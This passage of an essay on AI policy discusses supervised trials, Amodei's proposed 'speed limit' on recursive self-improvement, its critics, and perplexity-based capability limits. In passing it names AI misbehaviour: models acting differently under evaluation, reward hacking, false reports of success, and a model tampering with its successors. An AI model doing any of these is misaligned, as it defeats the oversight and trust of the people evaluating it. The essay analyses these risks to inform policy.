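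This could largely make up for weak transfer. In the earlier example, chatbots at 90 percent adoption had an 18 percent chance of revealing the high-stakes danger. If a is 0.5, a trial in the high-stakes setting would need only about 3 percent of κ to have the same chance of producing information. Nobody has measured the value of a for AI, but the comparison shows why a few supervised months in one bank could be more informative than years of chatbot use.

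Without regulation, developers in the model test less than they should. They don't bear all the harm to other people, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that they are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on the harm, the standard economic remedy, hardly affects a developer that is sure its system is harmless, because that developer expects to pay almost nothing. A regulator could raise the tax to compensate only if it knew what each developer believed.

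Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best outcome without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs. More than 50 financial regulators have set up similar trials, known as sandboxes, since the United Kingdom introduced them in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a trial that the developer ran voluntarily.

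The weakest assumption is that harm during the trial equals long-run harm plus an error that averages zero. Evaluation awareness could make the trial understate long-run harm almost every time. The choice of users could too, since people picked for their reliability will try few of the things a criminal would. Harm is also not always proportional to the number of users. If one person could use a system to start an epidemic, limiting the trial to 1,000 people would reduce the risk only if the developer chose those people carefully.

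### A waiting period for AI research

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the two leading American AI companies called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That November, he outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

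The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that the 14-day wait could grow over time and that the company had also postponed training its next model.

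Acemoglu and Lensman analyze a policy of this kind, which they also call a sandbox. Sectors where the technology can do little harm may use it freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving the decision to firms that bear only part of the harm. Such firms adopt too early, and often in the wrong order, because the most dangerous use for society may be among the safest for the firm. AI research fits this description because a company gains a lead over its rivals by using its newest model there first, while everyone would share the harm from a dangerous successor. Amodei's wait would put other uses ahead of AI research.

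It is less clear how much anyone can learn in 90 days. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, 90 quiet days would halve μ from 0.2 to 0.1 only if a real danger would typically appear within about 111 days. For the same danger, 14 quiet days would lower μ to 0.18. If the danger would take 20 years to appear, as in their example, 90 quiet days would lower μ to 0.198. A short wait therefore helps against flaws that tests and early users find quickly, but offers almost no protection against those that take years to appear.

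If Gans is right that learning requires use, the answer also depends on k. Customers will use the new model for programming, which is similar enough to AI research to expose reckless shortcuts or false reports of success. But customers don't use the model to train its successors, so it gets no chance to tamper with them. Waiting would reveal little about that danger unless the company or outside evaluators built tests for it.

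Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly instead of stopping. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks in total.

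Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favorable but wants a longer wait. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model suggests that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Waiting 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland also sees some value in practicing the technique before it matters more.

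In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean instead propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of self-improvement by a year, though they don't expect that to be enough either. Lifland would prefer to pause this research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

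These forecasts measure how much time a policy would gain, not what people would learn in that time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, in which case a few well-used months could help a lot. Mowshowitz doubts this (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the fixed number of days, because a fixed wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything.

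### Limits that depend on safeguards

The capability limits Altman and Brockman proposed, which Constantin describes, avoid this weakness because companies would stay below each limit until their safeguards were adequate, however long that took. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower scores being better. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a specific milestone, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

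In Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms, such limits would keep each step small enough for earlier experience to remain useful. This works only if models with similar perplexity need similar safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, published figures on December 4 that cast doubt on that assumption. Anthropic measured almost the same logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, but on its index of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference in capability comes from training done after the stage at which companies measure perplexity. A company could therefore stay below the limit and still produce a model that its old safeguards don't suit.

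Kaplan also warned that the limit could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Reward hacking arises in that stage, and its failures are harder to anticipate. Each company also measures perplexity on its own private code, so the results can't be compared. OpenAI's proposal left the question of outside checks open, and Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief.

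In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), also at the AI Futures Project, objects to any plan that lets companies proceed once they have argued that their safeguards are adequate. Better measurement would not resolve this objection. Westover says that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve weak arguments, and companies would go on taking the same risks with official approval. Westover adds that companies that wait until the last moment to slow down may find that it takes longer than expected.

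Partial transfer makes convincing arguments even harder to make, because until a company crosses a limit, all its evidence comes from models below that limit. But a fixed wait doesn't remove the need for judgment either, since the agency would have to decide whether to extend it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that lawmakers will adopt a flawed version unless experts work out a better one.

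The two proposals could be combined with the kind of trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. A company might wait 60 days, present its evidence to outside evaluators, and then let the new model do 1 percent of the company's capability research under close monitoring before allowing more. The trial would take place in the high-stakes setting, so its results would apply there directly. It could still miss a flaw that passed from a model to its successor and became visible only a generation later, so the company would need to protect an earlier model to return to.
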